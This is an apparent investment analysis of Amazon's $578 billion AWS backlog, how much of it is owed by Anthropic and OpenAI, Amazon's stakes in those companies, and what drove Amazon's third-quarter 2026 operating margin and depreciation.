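AWS's customers often commit to buying computing years before they use it. At the end of September 2026, Amazon had a backlog of $578 billion in these commitments, about three times AWS's annual revenue run rate of $184 billion. Management cites this backlog as evidence that AWS can keep growing at about 40% a year. But more than 40% of the backlog may come from two AI developers, Anthropic and OpenAI, in which Amazon has invested $68 billion.

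### What counts as backlog

**Backlog** is the value of services that customers have contracted for but Amazon has not yet delivered or recorded as revenue. Suppose a hospital group signs a three-year AWS contract for $36 million, at $12 million a year. On the day it signs, Amazon's backlog rises by $36 million and its revenue doesn't change. After a year of service, Amazon has recorded $12 million of revenue and $24 million of backlog remains. Amazon spreads revenue over the term this way when a customer buys a fixed quantity of computing, according to the accounting policy on edgar.tools.

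Amazon can receive the cash before or after it records the revenue. If the hospital group pays the first $12 million when it signs, Amazon hasn't earned any of it yet, so the backlog is still $36 million. If the group pays monthly after receiving its bills, the cash comes in slightly later than the revenue.

A letter of intent records that two companies plan to reach an agreement, usually without obliging either to buy or sell anything. If the hospital group had signed only a letter of intent, Amazon would have added nothing to its backlog.

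Amazon's published figure also excludes shorter contracts and on-demand use. It covers only contracts with original terms of more than a year, according to EconoTimes' *Amazon Reports $578 Billion in Commitments, Keeps $220 Billion 2026 Plan* (2026), which draws on the quarterly filing. The $578 billion is for Amazon as a whole, but nearly all discussion treats it as AWS's backlog because AWS accounts for most of it.

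### How fast it grew and how long it will last

Backlog was $496 billion at the end of June, according to *AWS backlog reaches US$496 billion; Amazon to double power capacity by end-2027* (Chen, 2026), so it grew by $82 billion in the third quarter. Customers must have signed more than that, because AWS was also delivering on older contracts. New commitments would be $128 billion if all of AWS's $46.0 billion of third-quarter sales came out of the backlog, and $82 billion if none did.

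The backlog has nearly tripled from the $200 billion that PYMNTS's *Jassy Bets Big on AI Agents as AWS Surges 22%* reported a year earlier. That was a low starting point, since Jassy said at the time that it excluded new deals Amazon had yet to announce.

AWS's $578 billion backlog equals 3.1 years of sales at the current annual run rate of $184 billion, but AWS will take much longer to deliver it because the contracts have an average of 6.1 years left, weighted by value. If every contract had exactly 6.1 years left and customers used the same amount each year, the backlog would produce about $95 billion of revenue a year, roughly half the run rate.

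Backlogs with the same average time remaining can produce very different revenue in the first year. A $200 billion backlog made up entirely of contracts with six years left would produce $33 billion in its first year. If half the value had two years left and the other half ten, the average would still be six years, but the first year would bring in $60 billion. Contracts for data centers that Amazon hasn't finished building reduce first-year revenue because they produce little at first.

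### What Anthropic has promised

Anthropic's part of the backlog is the best documented because the company filed a prospectus in October for its planned initial public offering. The prospectus describes a commitment to spend at least $110 billion on AWS from May 2026 through April 2036.

Anthropic must pay at least that amount even if it uses less computing, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026). If it had used only $60 billion of computing by the end of the contract, for example, it would owe Amazon the other $50 billion. It can cancel only if Amazon seriously breaches the contract and doesn't fix the breach.

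Anthropic announced the deal in April as a commitment of more than $100 billion for up to 5 gigawatts of new capacity. The full 5 gigawatts would exceed the 3.8 gigawatts AWS added for all its customers in the year to September 2025. Anthropic was already using over a million of Amazon's Trainium2 chips.

Sean calculates that Anthropic's minimum commitment of $110 billion is about 19% of AWS's backlog. The share still outstanding in September was probably nearer 18%, since Anthropic had used five months of the contract by then. Spread evenly, the minimum is $11 billion a year, or 6% of AWS's run rate. Anthropic's share of the backlog is much larger because its contract runs for ten years.

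Anthropic can afford the early payments. It had $131.9 billion of cash and short-term investments at the end of September and had committed to pay all its suppliers $69.8 billion over the following twelve months. Its revenue was $17.0 billion in the third quarter, more than in the first half of the year.

Anthropic's later payments depend on its further growth. It has signed contracts for $895.4 billion of computing and infrastructure in total, about 13 times its annualized third-quarter revenue. Its computing and infrastructure costs rose 77% between the second and third quarters, while revenue rose 47%. Those costs equaled 58% of revenue.

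### What OpenAI has promised

OpenAI's commitment is larger, but less is public about its terms. In November 2025, OpenAI agreed to buy $38 billion of computing from AWS over seven years. In February 2026, they expanded the agreement by $100 billion over eight years, including about 2 gigawatts of Trainium capacity. Spread evenly, the $138 billion comes to about $18 billion a year. In their announcements, the companies didn't explain what OpenAI would owe if it used less computing than it agreed to buy.

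Amazon also lists OpenAI among the customers that signed new AWS agreements around the third quarter, without giving an amount. If the backlog includes all $138 billion from OpenAI's earlier agreements and Anthropic's $110 billion, the two companies account for $248 billion of it, or 43%. The computing AWS has already delivered would lower that share, and OpenAI's newest agreement could raise it.

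### Amazon's stakes in both companies

Amazon had invested $18 billion in Anthropic by the end of June. EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google’s $10 Billion Option* (2026) breaks this down into $8 billion of convertible notes, which are loans that can turn into shares, and $10 billion of nonvoting preferred shares. Amazon bought the notes between 2023 and 2025 and the shares in the second quarter of 2026. It has committed up to another $15 billion.

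Amazon's investment in OpenAI is larger and more recent. It invested $15 billion in the first quarter of 2026 and the remaining $35 billion by its July filing, according to 财闻's *亚马逊完成对OpenAI总计500亿美元全额投资* (2026).

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---:|---:|
| Commitment to AWS | at least $110 billion | $138 billion announced |
| Average per year, if spread evenly | $11 billion | about $18 billion |
| Amazon's investment so far | $18 billion | $50 billion |
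| Further investment committed | up to $15 billion | none announced |
| Investment so far as a share of the commitment | 16% | 36% |

Amazon's investments in Anthropic and OpenAI each came with a computing contract. The Next Web's *Amazon puts up to $25 billion more into Anthropic* described the April deal with Anthropic as a single agreement covering both investment and computing, and noted its similarity to the OpenAI deal two months earlier.

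### Is Amazon paying its own customers?

One objection to these arrangements is that Amazon partly funds its own sales. The Decoder described the Anthropic deal this way, with Amazon investing in Anthropic and Anthropic spending money on AWS.

The accounting makes such a loop look better than it is. Suppose Amazon buys $5 billion of shares in an AI company, which then spends the $5 billion on AWS. Amazon records the shares as a $5 billion asset rather than a cost. AWS records $5 billion of sales and counts what remains after the cost of providing the computing as operating income, even though all the cash it received came from Amazon.

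Free cash flow also improves, because it excludes the $5 billion share purchase but includes the money when it comes back to Amazon. Amazon reported free cash flow of minus $42.4 billion for the twelve months, which excludes the at least $60 billion it invested in OpenAI and Anthropic over the same period.

Amazon has invested $68 billion in the two companies so far, enough to cover 27% of the $248 billion they owe over the full length of their contracts. Another $15 billion would raise that to 33%. The rest has to come from the companies' customers, lenders and other investors.

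Amazon's investments could cover a much larger share of the two companies' AWS commitments in the first few years. Its $50 billion would pay for nearly three years of OpenAI's commitment at an even pace, and the $10 billion it invested in Anthropic in 2026 would pay for almost a year of Anthropic's. According to *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by capefearadvisors, the remaining money for Anthropic becomes available as Amazon reaches milestones in supplying computing. Anthropic could therefore receive more of this money at about the time its AWS bills rise.

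Nobody can trace which dollars go toward which bill, but Anthropic has plenty of money from other sources. Amazon supplied $5 billion of the $65 billion Anthropic raised in its latest funding round. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue alone was nearly as much as Amazon has invested in it since 2023. Almost half of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came through cloud providers' marketplaces, where businesses pay to use its Claude models. The objection is therefore fairly weak for Anthropic as an account of where the money comes from. It is stronger for OpenAI, where Amazon's investment is both larger and a bigger share of the commitment.

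### What the contracts protect against

Amazon's defenders can argue that the contracts are binding. Anthropic's minimum payment doesn't fall if people lose interest in Claude or its engineers find ways to use less computing power, whereas an AWS customer paying on demand could cut its bill by switching off servers.

But a minimum payment gives little protection if the customer runs out of money. Amazon would then lose future revenue and much of the value of its stake in that customer. Its stake in Anthropic was worth $74.2 billion on paper in an April filing (Fortune, 2026), and both that value and the contract depend on demand for AI.

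Amazon could rent the unused servers to someone else. That would be easy now, since management says AWS can't meet demand and that short-term capacity on older Trainium chips sells for more than it did in the first half of the year. It would be harder if a downturn left Anthropic or OpenAI unable to pay, because other AI companies would probably be cutting back too.

Amazon also has to build the data centers before it can collect the money customers have committed. Sean points out that these commitments become revenue only as the cloud companies deliver working capacity.

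Management also responds that the backlog is diversified. Jassy described it that way on the October call, according to the transcript in 鲍's report, but gave no breakdown. New agreements include those with Meta, Nvidia, Salesforce, Verizon and NATO, which at least shows that other large organizations are signing.

Excluding the two AI companies' $248 billion leaves about $330 billion for other customers, 65% more than the entire backlog a year earlier. The rest of the backlog therefore appears to be growing quickly too, unless OpenAI's newest agreement is very large. Some of the $330 billion must come from other AI developers, such as Meta, whose demand could weaken at the same time.

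### The missing customer figures

Amazon could largely settle the argument by publishing how much of the backlog and of each quarter's AWS revenue comes from companies in which it owns large stakes. Under US accounting rules, companies must disclose when a single customer provides at least 10% of their total revenue. Amazon had sales of $716.9 billion in 2025, so a customer would have to spend more than $70 billion a year to meet that threshold. A company could be AWS's largest customer by far and still spend less than that.

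The revenue figure matters most for judging the growth AWS has already reported. AWS's quarterly sales rose by $13.0 billion from a year earlier. All other customers contributed 33 of the 39 percentage points of growth if Anthropic and OpenAI provided $2 billion of that increase, but only 15 points if the two provided $8 billion.

Anthropic's accounts provide a rough upper limit on its spending with AWS. It spent $9.9 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter, but that total also covered Google, Microsoft and other suppliers. If half went to AWS, that would be $4.9 billion, or 11% of AWS's sales. It could also explain up to 38% of AWS's growth over the year, depending on how much Anthropic paid AWS in the third quarter of 2025. These estimates exclude OpenAI's spending.

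Investors would also need a schedule showing how much revenue Amazon expects from the backlog each year, and how much of that revenue customers must pay even if they use less. A backlog that AWS will mostly deliver after 2030 depends far more on the AI companies' long-term success than one it will deliver by 2028.

### Two more years of 40% growth

Jassy expects AWS's sales to grow by over 40% in both 2027 and 2028. 鲍 said Amazon's management rarely gives such forecasts. The company's regular guidance covers only the next quarter.

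AWS sold $125.8 billion in the first three quarters of 2026. If its fourth-quarter sales are 9% higher than the third quarter's, the year's total will be about $176 billion. The table starts from that total and applies growth of exactly 40%.

| Year | AWS sales, $ billion | Increase from the year before, $ billion | Growth |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 2025 | 128.7 | | |
| 2026 (estimate) | 176 | 47 | 37% |
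| 2027 (at 40%) | 246 | 70 | 40% |
| 2028 (at 40%) | 345 | 99 | 40% |

This is close to AWS's current growth rate, but AWS would have to sustain it for nine more quarters. In the last quarter of 2028, its sales would be about $98 billion, up about $8 billion from the quarter before. Its largest quarter-to-quarter increase so far is $4.6 billion.

The backlog is close to the $591 billion that AWS would sell in 2027 and 2028 together, but it covers only part of those years' sales because many of the contracts run well into the 2030s. At the even pace of $95 billion a year, the current backlog would supply 39% of the sales needed in 2027 and 27% of those needed in 2028. The rest would have to come from on-demand use, shorter contracts and agreements that customers have yet to sign.

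That is less worrying than it sounds, because AWS has never depended on its backlog for all its sales. In September 2025 the backlog was $200 billion, or 1.2 times the $161.4 billion AWS sold over the next twelve months. It is now about 2.5 times what AWS would sell over the next twelve months if it kept growing at 9% a quarter. The longer contracts account for some of that increase, but AWS still has more contracted business, relative to its size, than it had before its growth rate nearly doubled.

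In July, management said that customers had also reserved most of the capacity AWS plans to build for 2027 and 2028, according to StatementDog's summary. Jassy said in October that AWS had visibility into 2029 on its largest deals, which are for hundreds of megawatts or more, Millward reported. AWS is holding some capacity back from those deals.

The 2027 forecast depends mainly on whether Amazon can open data centers on time. Its plan to double power capacity by the end of 2027 would provide enough capacity for the growth forecast that year. The 2028 forecast is less certain because it requires more capacity than that plan provides and depends on AI companies continuing to increase their spending for two more years.

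### A trillion dollars in five to ten years

Jassy also expects AWS to reach $1 trillion of annual revenue in five to ten years. No company has ever had sales that high.

The two ends of that range are very different forecasts. If AWS reaches $345 billion in 2028, it would have to grow about 43% a year for three more years to reach $1 trillion by 2031. That is slightly faster than in 2027 and 2028, and from a much larger base. In 2031 alone, AWS would add about $300 billion of sales, far more than its current run rate.

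To reach $1 trillion in annual sales by 2036, AWS would need to grow only 14% a year after 2028, slower than in any of the past five quarters. It could still meet that date after a disappointing start. If AWS grew 25% in both 2027 and 2028, its 2028 sales would be about $275 billion. It would then need to grow about 18% a year to reach $1 trillion by 2036, or 54% a year to reach it by 2031.

| AWS reaches $1 trillion in | Growth needed each year after 2028, if 2027 and 2028 bring 40% | If they bring 25% |
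|---|---:|---:|
| 2031 | 43% | 54% |
| 2033 | 24% | 29% |
| 2036 | 14% | 18% |

Jassy bases his case for such a large market partly on the 85% of IT spending that still goes to companies' own systems. But he expects most of that spending to take 10 to 20 years to move to the cloud, so reaching $1 trillion by 2031 would depend heavily on AI. A date closer to 2036 would give ordinary computing more time to contribute.

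## Where the record operating margin came from

Amazon's operating margin was 13.9% in the third quarter of 2026, up from 9.7% a year earlier. More than half of the increase came from the absence of two large charges that had reduced the 2025 margin. Most of the rest came from the growth of AWS, which has a much higher margin than the stores. The segments themselves became only slightly more profitable.

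### An unusually low starting point

The margin rose by 4.2 percentage points, but the 2025 quarter included $4.3 billion of special charges, according to Amazon. It paid $2.5 billion to settle a case with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a US consumer protection agency that had accused it of signing people up for Prime without their clear consent. The other $1.8 billion was estimated severance, mostly for planned job cuts.

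Without these charges, operating income in the third quarter of 2025 would have been $21.7 billion and the margin about 12.0%. Measured against those figures, the margin rose 1.9 points to 13.9%, instead of 4.2 points, and operating income grew 29% instead of 61%.

Arguably, only the $2.5 billion FTC settlement should be removed, because such a payment is rare, while Amazon pays severance fairly often. It cut 27,000 jobs in 2023, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), and announced about 30,000 more cuts between October 2025 and January 2026. Amazon recorded the $1.8 billion in severance in 2025, but the savings on pay came mostly in 2026, so leaving out the severance counts the benefit of the job cuts without their cost. If only the settlement is removed, the 2025 margin is 11.1% and the improvement is 2.8 points.

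### What a bigger AWS does to the average

A company's margin can rise even if none of its businesses becomes more profitable, as long as the higher-margin ones make up a larger share of sales. This is called a mix effect. Suppose a bakery earns a 5% margin on bread and 35% on wedding cakes. If cakes make up 20% of its sales, its overall margin is 11%. If they grow to 25% of sales, the overall margin rises to 12.5%, although the margins on bread and cakes stay the same.

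AWS has a similar effect on Amazon because its share of sales rose from 18% to 23% in a year and its margin is several times that of the stores. The 2026 margins below come from 网易's *AI算力一装就售罄！亚马逊(AMZN.US)Q3放话* (2026), a Chinese-language summary of Amazon's call with analysts.

| Segment | Share of sales, Q3 2025 | Share of sales, Q3 2026 | Operating margin, Q3 2025 | Operating margin, Q3 2026 |
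|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| AWS | 18.3% | 22.8% | 34.6% | 38.7% |
| North America | 59.0% | 55.9% | 4.5% | 7.7% |
| International | 22.7% | 21.3% | 2.9% | 3.7% |
| Amazon as a whole | 100% | 100% | 9.7% | 13.9% |

The mix effect is each segment's change in share of sales multiplied by its 2025 margin. AWS gained about 4.5 points of share at a margin of 34.6%, which adds 1.5 points to Amazon's margin. The two retail segments together lost the same share at much lower margins, which subtracts about 0.2 points. The rest of the increase came from changes in the segments' own margins, weighted by their 2026 shares.

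| Segment | Effect of its changed share, points | Effect of its changed margin, points |
|---|---:|---:|
| AWS | +1.5 | +0.9 |
| North America | −0.1 | +1.8 |
| International | −0.04 | +0.2 |
| Total | +1.4 | +2.9 |

The two totals add up to 4.2 points before rounding. The split is almost the same when the mix effect is calculated with 2026 margins and the rest with 2025 shares.

On these figures, higher margins within the segments contributed twice as much as changes in the segments' shares of sales, and North America contributed the most. But special charges had lowered the segments' margins in the 2025 quarter. The charges equaled 2.4% of that quarter's sales, so their absence accounts for most of the 2.9-point increase.

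### Putting the charges back where they belong

The entire FTC settlement fell on the North America segment. Without it, the segment's third-quarter 2025 margin would have been 6.9%, and the rise to 7.7% in 2026 would have been 0.8 points instead of 3.2.

The severance is harder to assign, because Amazon said it affected all three segments but didn't give each segment's share. According to VectorShift's summary of the 2025 call, International's margin would have risen that year without its severance costs. The margin had been about 3.6% a year earlier, so International's share must have been at least $0.3 billion. That leaves up to $1.5 billion for AWS and North America.

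The next table shows three possible ways to divide that $1.5 billion. The first three columns of figures are 2025 margins excluding special charges, and the last two split the remaining improvement of about 1.9 points.

| Where the $1.5 billion fell | AWS, Q3 2025 | North America, Q3 2025 | International, Q3 2025 | Mix effect, points | Change within segments, points |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
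| All on North America | 34.6% | 8.3% | 3.7% | 1.2 | 0.6 |
| Half on each | 36.9% | 7.6% | 3.7% | 1.4 | 0.5 |
| All on AWS | 39.2% | 6.9% | 3.7% | 1.5 | 0.4 |

Segment mix accounts for between two-thirds and four-fifths of the underlying improvement, however the severance charge was divided among the segments. It is much less clear which segment improved. If North America bore the whole $1.5 billion, its underlying margin fell over the year from 8.3% to 7.7%. If AWS bore it all, AWS's underlying margin fell from 39.2% to 38.7%. If they split it evenly, AWS's margin rose by nearly two percentage points and North America's barely rose.

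Severance does not distort comparisons with more recent quarters. In the first quarter of 2026, North America's margin was 7.9% and International's was 3.6%, according to *Amazon.com, Inc. Q1 FY2026 Earnings Call*, a transcript and summary. Subtracting their profits from Amazon's total implies an AWS margin of about 38%. All three margins were close to their third-quarter levels, yet Amazon's overall margin rose from 13.1% in the first quarter to 13.9% in the third. AWS's growing share of sales accounts for about 0.6 points of that 0.8-point increase.

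### Prime Day's part in the mix

Part of the increase in AWS's share of sales came from the timing of Prime Day rather than from demand for computing. Amazon moved most of the event into the second quarter, which took roughly $7 billion of retail sales out of the third. With those sales added back, AWS's share would have been 22.0% instead of 22.8%.

The effect on the margin depends on how profitable Prime Day is, which Amazon doesn't publish. Discounts reduce the profit on each item, but brands also buy more advertising during the event. If the missing sales had earned the retail segments' average margin of 6.6%, including them would have lowered Amazon's third-quarter margin to about 13.7%. If they had earned nothing, the margin would have been 13.4%. The move would have made no difference only if Prime Day sales had the same margin as Amazon as a whole, including AWS.

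The first nine months of the year are a fairer comparison because they include Prime Day in both 2025 and 2026. Amazon's operating margin over that period rose from 10.9% to 13.6%. Excluding the special charges in 2025 and about $1.2 billion of unusual gains in the second quarter of 2026, it rose from 11.8% to 13.4%. That 1.6-point increase is only slightly smaller than the third quarter's 1.9 points, so most of the gain does not depend on when Prime Day took place.

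### Cheaper deliveries of cheaper goods

Amazon credits lower delivery costs for some of the improvement in its stores. It keeps goods closer to likely buyers, which shortens delivery distances, and packs more items into each box. Shipping costs rose 11% in the third quarter while the number of items sold rose 12%, NetEase reported. Had fuel and long-distance trucking not become more expensive, shipping costs would have risen 8%, and the cost per item would have fallen by nearly 4% instead of about 1%.

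Robots reduce the cost of handling goods in Amazon's warehouses. Olsavsky, the chief financial officer, said Amazon now uses more than a million of them and doubled its fleet of robotic arms in 2026. The cost of fulfilling each item has reportedly fallen for a fourth year in a row.

Amazon hasn't published how much of this saving comes from robots, but the value of a small improvement can be estimated from its 2025 accounts. Its fulfillment expense, which is mainly the cost of running warehouses, was $27.7 billion in the third quarter of 2025. If that expense had otherwise grown in line with the number of items, a 1% reduction in fulfillment cost per item would have saved about $0.3 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or 0.15 percentage points of Amazon's operating margin.

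A lower cost per item doesn't necessarily raise the margin, though, because the average item may also bring in less revenue. Dollar sales in the two retail segments rose only 6%, about half as fast as the number of items. Shipping costs therefore took a larger share of retail sales than a year earlier, even though each delivery cost less. Groceries and everyday essentials now make up about half of the items Amazon sells, and shipping a $4 tube of toothpaste takes up a much larger share of its price than shipping a $50 lamp.

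In 2025, MBI Deep Dives' *Amazon 3Q'25 Update*, an investment analysis, suggested that further margin gains in retail might be harder to find. From 2015 until late 2022, Amazon's combined shipping and fulfillment costs almost always grew faster than the number of items sold. They then grew more slowly than items sold, but by 2025 the two growth rates were close again. The one-point gap between growth in items sold and growth in shipping costs in 2026 fits that view, although the gap would have been four points without the rise in fuel and trucking prices.

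Jassy thinks investors underrate the stores. On the October call, he said the margins of both retail segments had risen by nearly 10 points over the past several years, and the retail business had a double-digit operating margin including advertising. The segments' reported margins of 7.7% and 3.7% also include advertising, so Jassy's figure presumably leaves out some newer businesses that lose money, but Amazon hasn't published a calculation.

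### Advertising

Advertising probably earns Amazon much more profit per dollar of revenue than selling goods does, since Amazon doesn't have to buy, store or deliver a product to sell an ad. Amazon includes advertising profit in its retail segments and doesn't report it separately.

Advertising made up 9.7% of Amazon's total sales in the third quarter, down from 9.8% a year earlier. But its share of sales in the two retail segments rose from 12.0% to 12.6%, because advertising grew faster than the stores even in a slow quarter. If a dollar of advertising revenue earns 40 cents more profit than the average dollar of other retail revenue, that shift added about 0.2 percentage points to Amazon's overall margin. The 40 cents is only an illustration, but even doubling it would account for less than half a point.

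### The job cuts

In October 2025, Amazon announced that it would cut about 14,000 corporate jobs. In January 2026, it announced about 16,000 more cuts to reduce layers of management and bureaucracy (Amazon, 2026). The two rounds equal nearly 9% of the roughly 350,000 corporate employees Amazon had when the cuts began (Fortune, 2025).

Amazon gave most of the affected employees 90 days to look for another job inside the company. Nearly all of those who left would therefore have been off the payroll by the summer, so third-quarter 2026 results reflected almost the full saving.

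If each of the 30,000 jobs had cost Amazon $200,000 a year in pay, shares and benefits, eliminating them would save $6 billion a year, or $1.5 billion a quarter. That is 0.7 percentage points of the third quarter's operating margin. The actual saving was probably smaller, because some of those employees found other jobs at Amazon and the company kept hiring in areas it considered important.

Even so, job cuts may be the largest cost saving of the year. If they improved the margin by 0.7 points, that would exceed the segments' entire underlying gain of about half a point, so increases in other costs, such as depreciation, memory and fuel, must have offset the rest.

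CRN's *Amazon Layoffs Hit Managers, Software Engineers, Scientists And Recruiters* reported that Jassy called the 2025 cuts "not really financially driven" and attributed them to culture. They still reduced Amazon's payroll, but a company can't repeat such savings every year without eventually losing people it needs.

Two smaller rounds of layoffs came too late to reduce third-quarter payroll costs. In early October 2026, Amazon was reportedly cutting fewer than 1,000 white-collar jobs, mainly in its stores division (Sinkewicz, 2026, *Amazon to cut nearly 1,000 white-collar jobs across stores division*). *Amazon reportedly cutting hundreds more jobs* (Miller, 2026) reported a second round on the day of the results.

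### AWS's costs and its own chips

AWS's operating income rose by $6.3 billion over the year and its sales by $13.0 billion, so it kept 49 cents of each additional dollar of sales, well above its average margin of 38.7%. If AWS bore $0.75 billion of the 2025 severance, the figure excluding that charge is about 43 cents.

The margin rose partly because some costs don't grow with sales. AWS needs more chips and electricity to serve more customers, but it can sell them the same database software. Olsavsky said AWS had also made better use of its capacity, controlled its fixed costs, and benefited from its own chips and network equipment.

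Designing its own chips can raise Amazon's margin because AWS avoids paying another company's profit on each one. On the first-quarter call, management said the chips offered a significant margin advantage, according to MarketBeat, but didn't give a figure. The chip business had an annual run rate of over $25 billion in the second quarter, or more than $6 billion in quarterly sales. If AWS earned 10 cents more on each of those dollars than it would with bought chips, its operating income would be about $0.6 billion higher each quarter, which would add 0.3 points to Amazon's margin. Only part of that would count toward the year-over-year improvement, since AWS was already using its own chips in 2025.

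AWS also passes some of the benefit on to customers through lower prices, which reduces what it keeps from each sale.

AI services, however, lower AWS's margin. Olsavsky said they have lower margins than the core services, and rising component prices reduce margins further. Jassy said AI margins are improving quickly. AWS's overall margin has held up so far, although much of the depreciation on its new equipment is still to come.

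### Looking for one-off gains

Amazon's operating income in the second quarter of 2026 included about $1.2 billion from tariff refunds and gains on energy contracts. Without them, that quarter's margin would have been about 13.1% instead of 13.7%.

Amazon mentioned no similar gain in the main figures it announced for the third quarter, and the published summaries of its call don't include one. Another gain of $1.2 billion is therefore unlikely, but a smaller one is possible. The third quarter's margin was only 0.2 points higher than the second's, which is about $0.4 billion of operating income, so even a gain of that size could account for the record.

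A hidden gain of that size would reduce the underlying improvement over 2025 only slightly, from 1.9 percentage points to 1.7.

### The record and the holiday quarter

The margin rose in each of the four quarters after the low of late 2025. The table also shows the margin excluding the special charges and unusual gains described above, as well as another $2.4 billion of special charges that Amazon recorded in the fourth quarter of 2025.

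| Quarter | Operating margin | Without large unusual items | AWS's share of sales |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Q3 2025 | 9.7% | 12.0% | 18.3% |
| Q4 2025 | 11.7% | 12.8% | 16.7% |
| Q1 2026 | 13.1% | 13.1% | 20.7% |
| Q2 2026 | 13.7% | 13.1% | 21.0% |
| Q3 2026 | 13.9% | 13.9% | 22.8% |
| Q4 2026, midpoint of guidance | 12.7% | | about 20.6% |

Unusual items make the reported rise in operating margin look larger and steadier than it was. Without them, the margin was flat from the first quarter of 2026 to the second, then rose 0.8 percentage points in the third, partly because the timing of Prime Day changed.

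For the fourth quarter, Amazon expects sales of $240 billion to $247 billion and operating income of $28.5 billion to $33.5 billion, Xinhua reported. The midpoints give an operating margin of 12.7%. To beat 13.9%, Amazon would need to exceed its guidance, or report operating income at the very top of its range and sales near the bottom.

Amazon's margin can fall in the holiday quarter without its businesses weakening, because shoppers buy more from the stores then, which reduces AWS's share of sales. If AWS's sales grow 9% from the third quarter, its share will fall to about 20.6%. That alone would lower Amazon's margin by roughly 0.7 points, more than half of the expected decline.

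Management also expects fuel and trucking inflation to be worse than in the third quarter. Amazon Leo, its satellite internet service, will add to costs because Amazon will still charge most of its spending on Leo against profit immediately. From early 2027, Amazon plans to record some of the cost of building and launching satellites as an asset and depreciate it over several years. This will raise reported operating margin for a time, even if Amazon spends just as much cash.

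At the midpoint of Amazon's fourth-quarter guidance, the operating margin would be about the same as the 12.8% it earned in the fourth quarter of 2025 before special charges, even though AWS's share of sales would be nearly four points higher. That shift toward AWS should add more than a point to the margin, so the guidance implies lower margins within the segments than a year earlier.

Amazon's guidance may be cautious. For the fourth quarter of 2025, Amazon forecast operating income of $21 billion to $26 billion, assuming no new restructurings or legal settlements. Its operating income before special charges was $27.4 billion, $3.9 billion above the midpoint. If Amazon beat the midpoint of its fourth-quarter 2026 forecast by the same amount, its operating margin would be about 14.3%, another record.

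## Why profit does not yet show the spending

Amazon bought $77.3 billion of property and equipment in the third quarter, equal to 38% of its sales, and still reported a record operating margin. By the end of September, it had not yet recorded most of that spending as an expense. It will do so through depreciation, over five or six years for servers and over decades for buildings.

### From purchase to income statement

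The print shop began using its press the day it arrived, but AWS often can't use its equipment right away. Suppose Amazon pays $6 million for servers in February, finishes installing them at the end of June and expects them to last five years.

In February, Amazon's cash falls by $6 million and the property on its balance sheet rises by the same amount. Profit doesn't change, because Amazon has exchanged one asset for another. Depreciation of $0.3 million a quarter begins in July, when the servers enter service.

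| Period | Cash paid | Depreciation | Value left on the balance sheet |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| January to March | $6.0 million | $0 | $6.0 million |
| April to June | $0 | $0 | $6.0 million |
| July to September | $0 | $0.3 million | $5.7 million |
| The next 19 quarters together | $0 | $5.7 million | $0 |

Amazon says AWS typically pays for land, power, buildings and equipment 6 to 24 months before it starts billing customers. Sometimes it pays for equipment after receiving it. Amazon's quarterly filing, *Form 10-Q* (2026), shows that the amount the company owed for property and equipment it had already acquired rose by $9.9 billion in the first quarter of 2026.

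The effect of the third quarter's $77.3 billion on profit depends on what Amazon bought. The table shows four extreme cases.

| If the whole $77.3 billion had bought | Depreciation per quarter |
|---|---:|
| Servers in service, lasting five years | $3.9 billion |
| Servers in service, lasting six years | $3.2 billion |
| Data center buildings in service, lasting 30 years | $0.6 billion |
| Sites still under construction | $0 |

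Amazon's actual purchases were a mixture of assets. If 60% of the spending went on five-year servers, 25% on finished buildings and the rest on unfinished sites, depreciation would come to about $2.5 billion a quarter, or 1.2% of third-quarter sales. The charge in the third quarter itself would be lower, because a server that entered service in September depreciated for only a few weeks of the quarter.

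Depreciation also takes years to catch up with higher spending. If a company starts spending $100 million a year on servers that it depreciates over five years, it records $20 million of depreciation in the first year, $40 million in the second and the full $100 million in the fifth. Even though its annual spending stays the same, its profit falls each year through the fifth year unless sales rise or other costs fall.

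### How far depreciation has risen

Amazon's depreciation was $41.9 billion in 2025, up 31% from 2024, according to PortfolioSavvy's *Depreciation of AMAZON COM INC*. Its purchases of property and equipment that year were $131.8 billion, about three times as much.

The cash flow statement uses a broader measure of depreciation, which also includes items such as the cost of films and music. That measure rose from $14.3 billion in the first quarter of 2025 to $18.9 billion in the first quarter of 2026, or from 9.2% of sales to 10.4%. Amazon's operating margin still rose from 11.8% to 13.1% over the same period.

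AWS's figures show how it kept its margin up. The quarterly depreciation in the table comes from Hudson Labs' *Amazon Server and Networking Equipment Useful Life Changes*, which compiles figures and extracts from Amazon's filings.

| Quarter | AWS depreciation, $ billion | Depreciation as a share of AWS sales | All other costs as a share | Operating margin |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Q1 2024 | 2.8 | 11.3% | 51.0% | 37.6% |
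| Q1 2025 | 4.4 | 15.0% | 45.5% | 39.5% |
| Q3 2025 | 5.6 | 17.1% | 48.2% | 34.6% |
| Q1 2026 | 7.3 | 19.4% | 43.0% | 37.7% |

As a share of AWS's sales, depreciation rose by eight percentage points between the first quarter of 2024 and the first quarter of 2026, while all other costs combined, including pay and electricity, fell by eight points. This left the margin almost unchanged.

AWS's depreciation grew 29% in the two quarters to March 2026. If it grew at the same rate over the next two, it would have reached about $9.4 billion in the third quarter, up from $5.6 billion a year earlier. That would be about 20% of AWS's sales. AWS's margin was 38.7% in the quarter, so its other costs would have fallen further, to about 41% of sales.

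The newsletter writer nikhs calculated that AWS's second-quarter margin, excluding a gain on energy contracts, was about 37.9%. That was slightly higher than in the first quarter, even though depreciation grew more than 30%.

More depreciation is coming. At the end of 2025, Amazon had $71.7 billion of construction in progress, the accounting category for assets that aren't yet ready to use, such as a half-built data center. That was up from $46.6 billion a year earlier and made up a fifth of Amazon's $357.0 billion in property and equipment after depreciation.

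AWS's property and equipment then grew from $190 billion to $223 billion in the first quarter of 2026, Fortune (2026) reported. That is a 17% increase, in a quarter when AWS's sales rose 6%.

Amazon was right to leave depreciation on unfinished sites out of its third-quarter profit, because those sites had no customers yet and so brought in no revenue. The margin will fall if they open and bring in less revenue, relative to their cost, than AWS's existing data centers do.

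### Five years or six

Amazon has to estimate how long its servers will last, and it has changed the estimate three times since 2022.

| From January | Change in useful life | Effect on that year's depreciation |
|---|---|---:|
| 2022 | Servers from four years to five; networking equipment from five to six | −$3.6 billion |
| 2024 | Servers from five years to six | −$3.2 billion |
| 2025 | Some servers and networking equipment from six years to five | +$1.4 billion |

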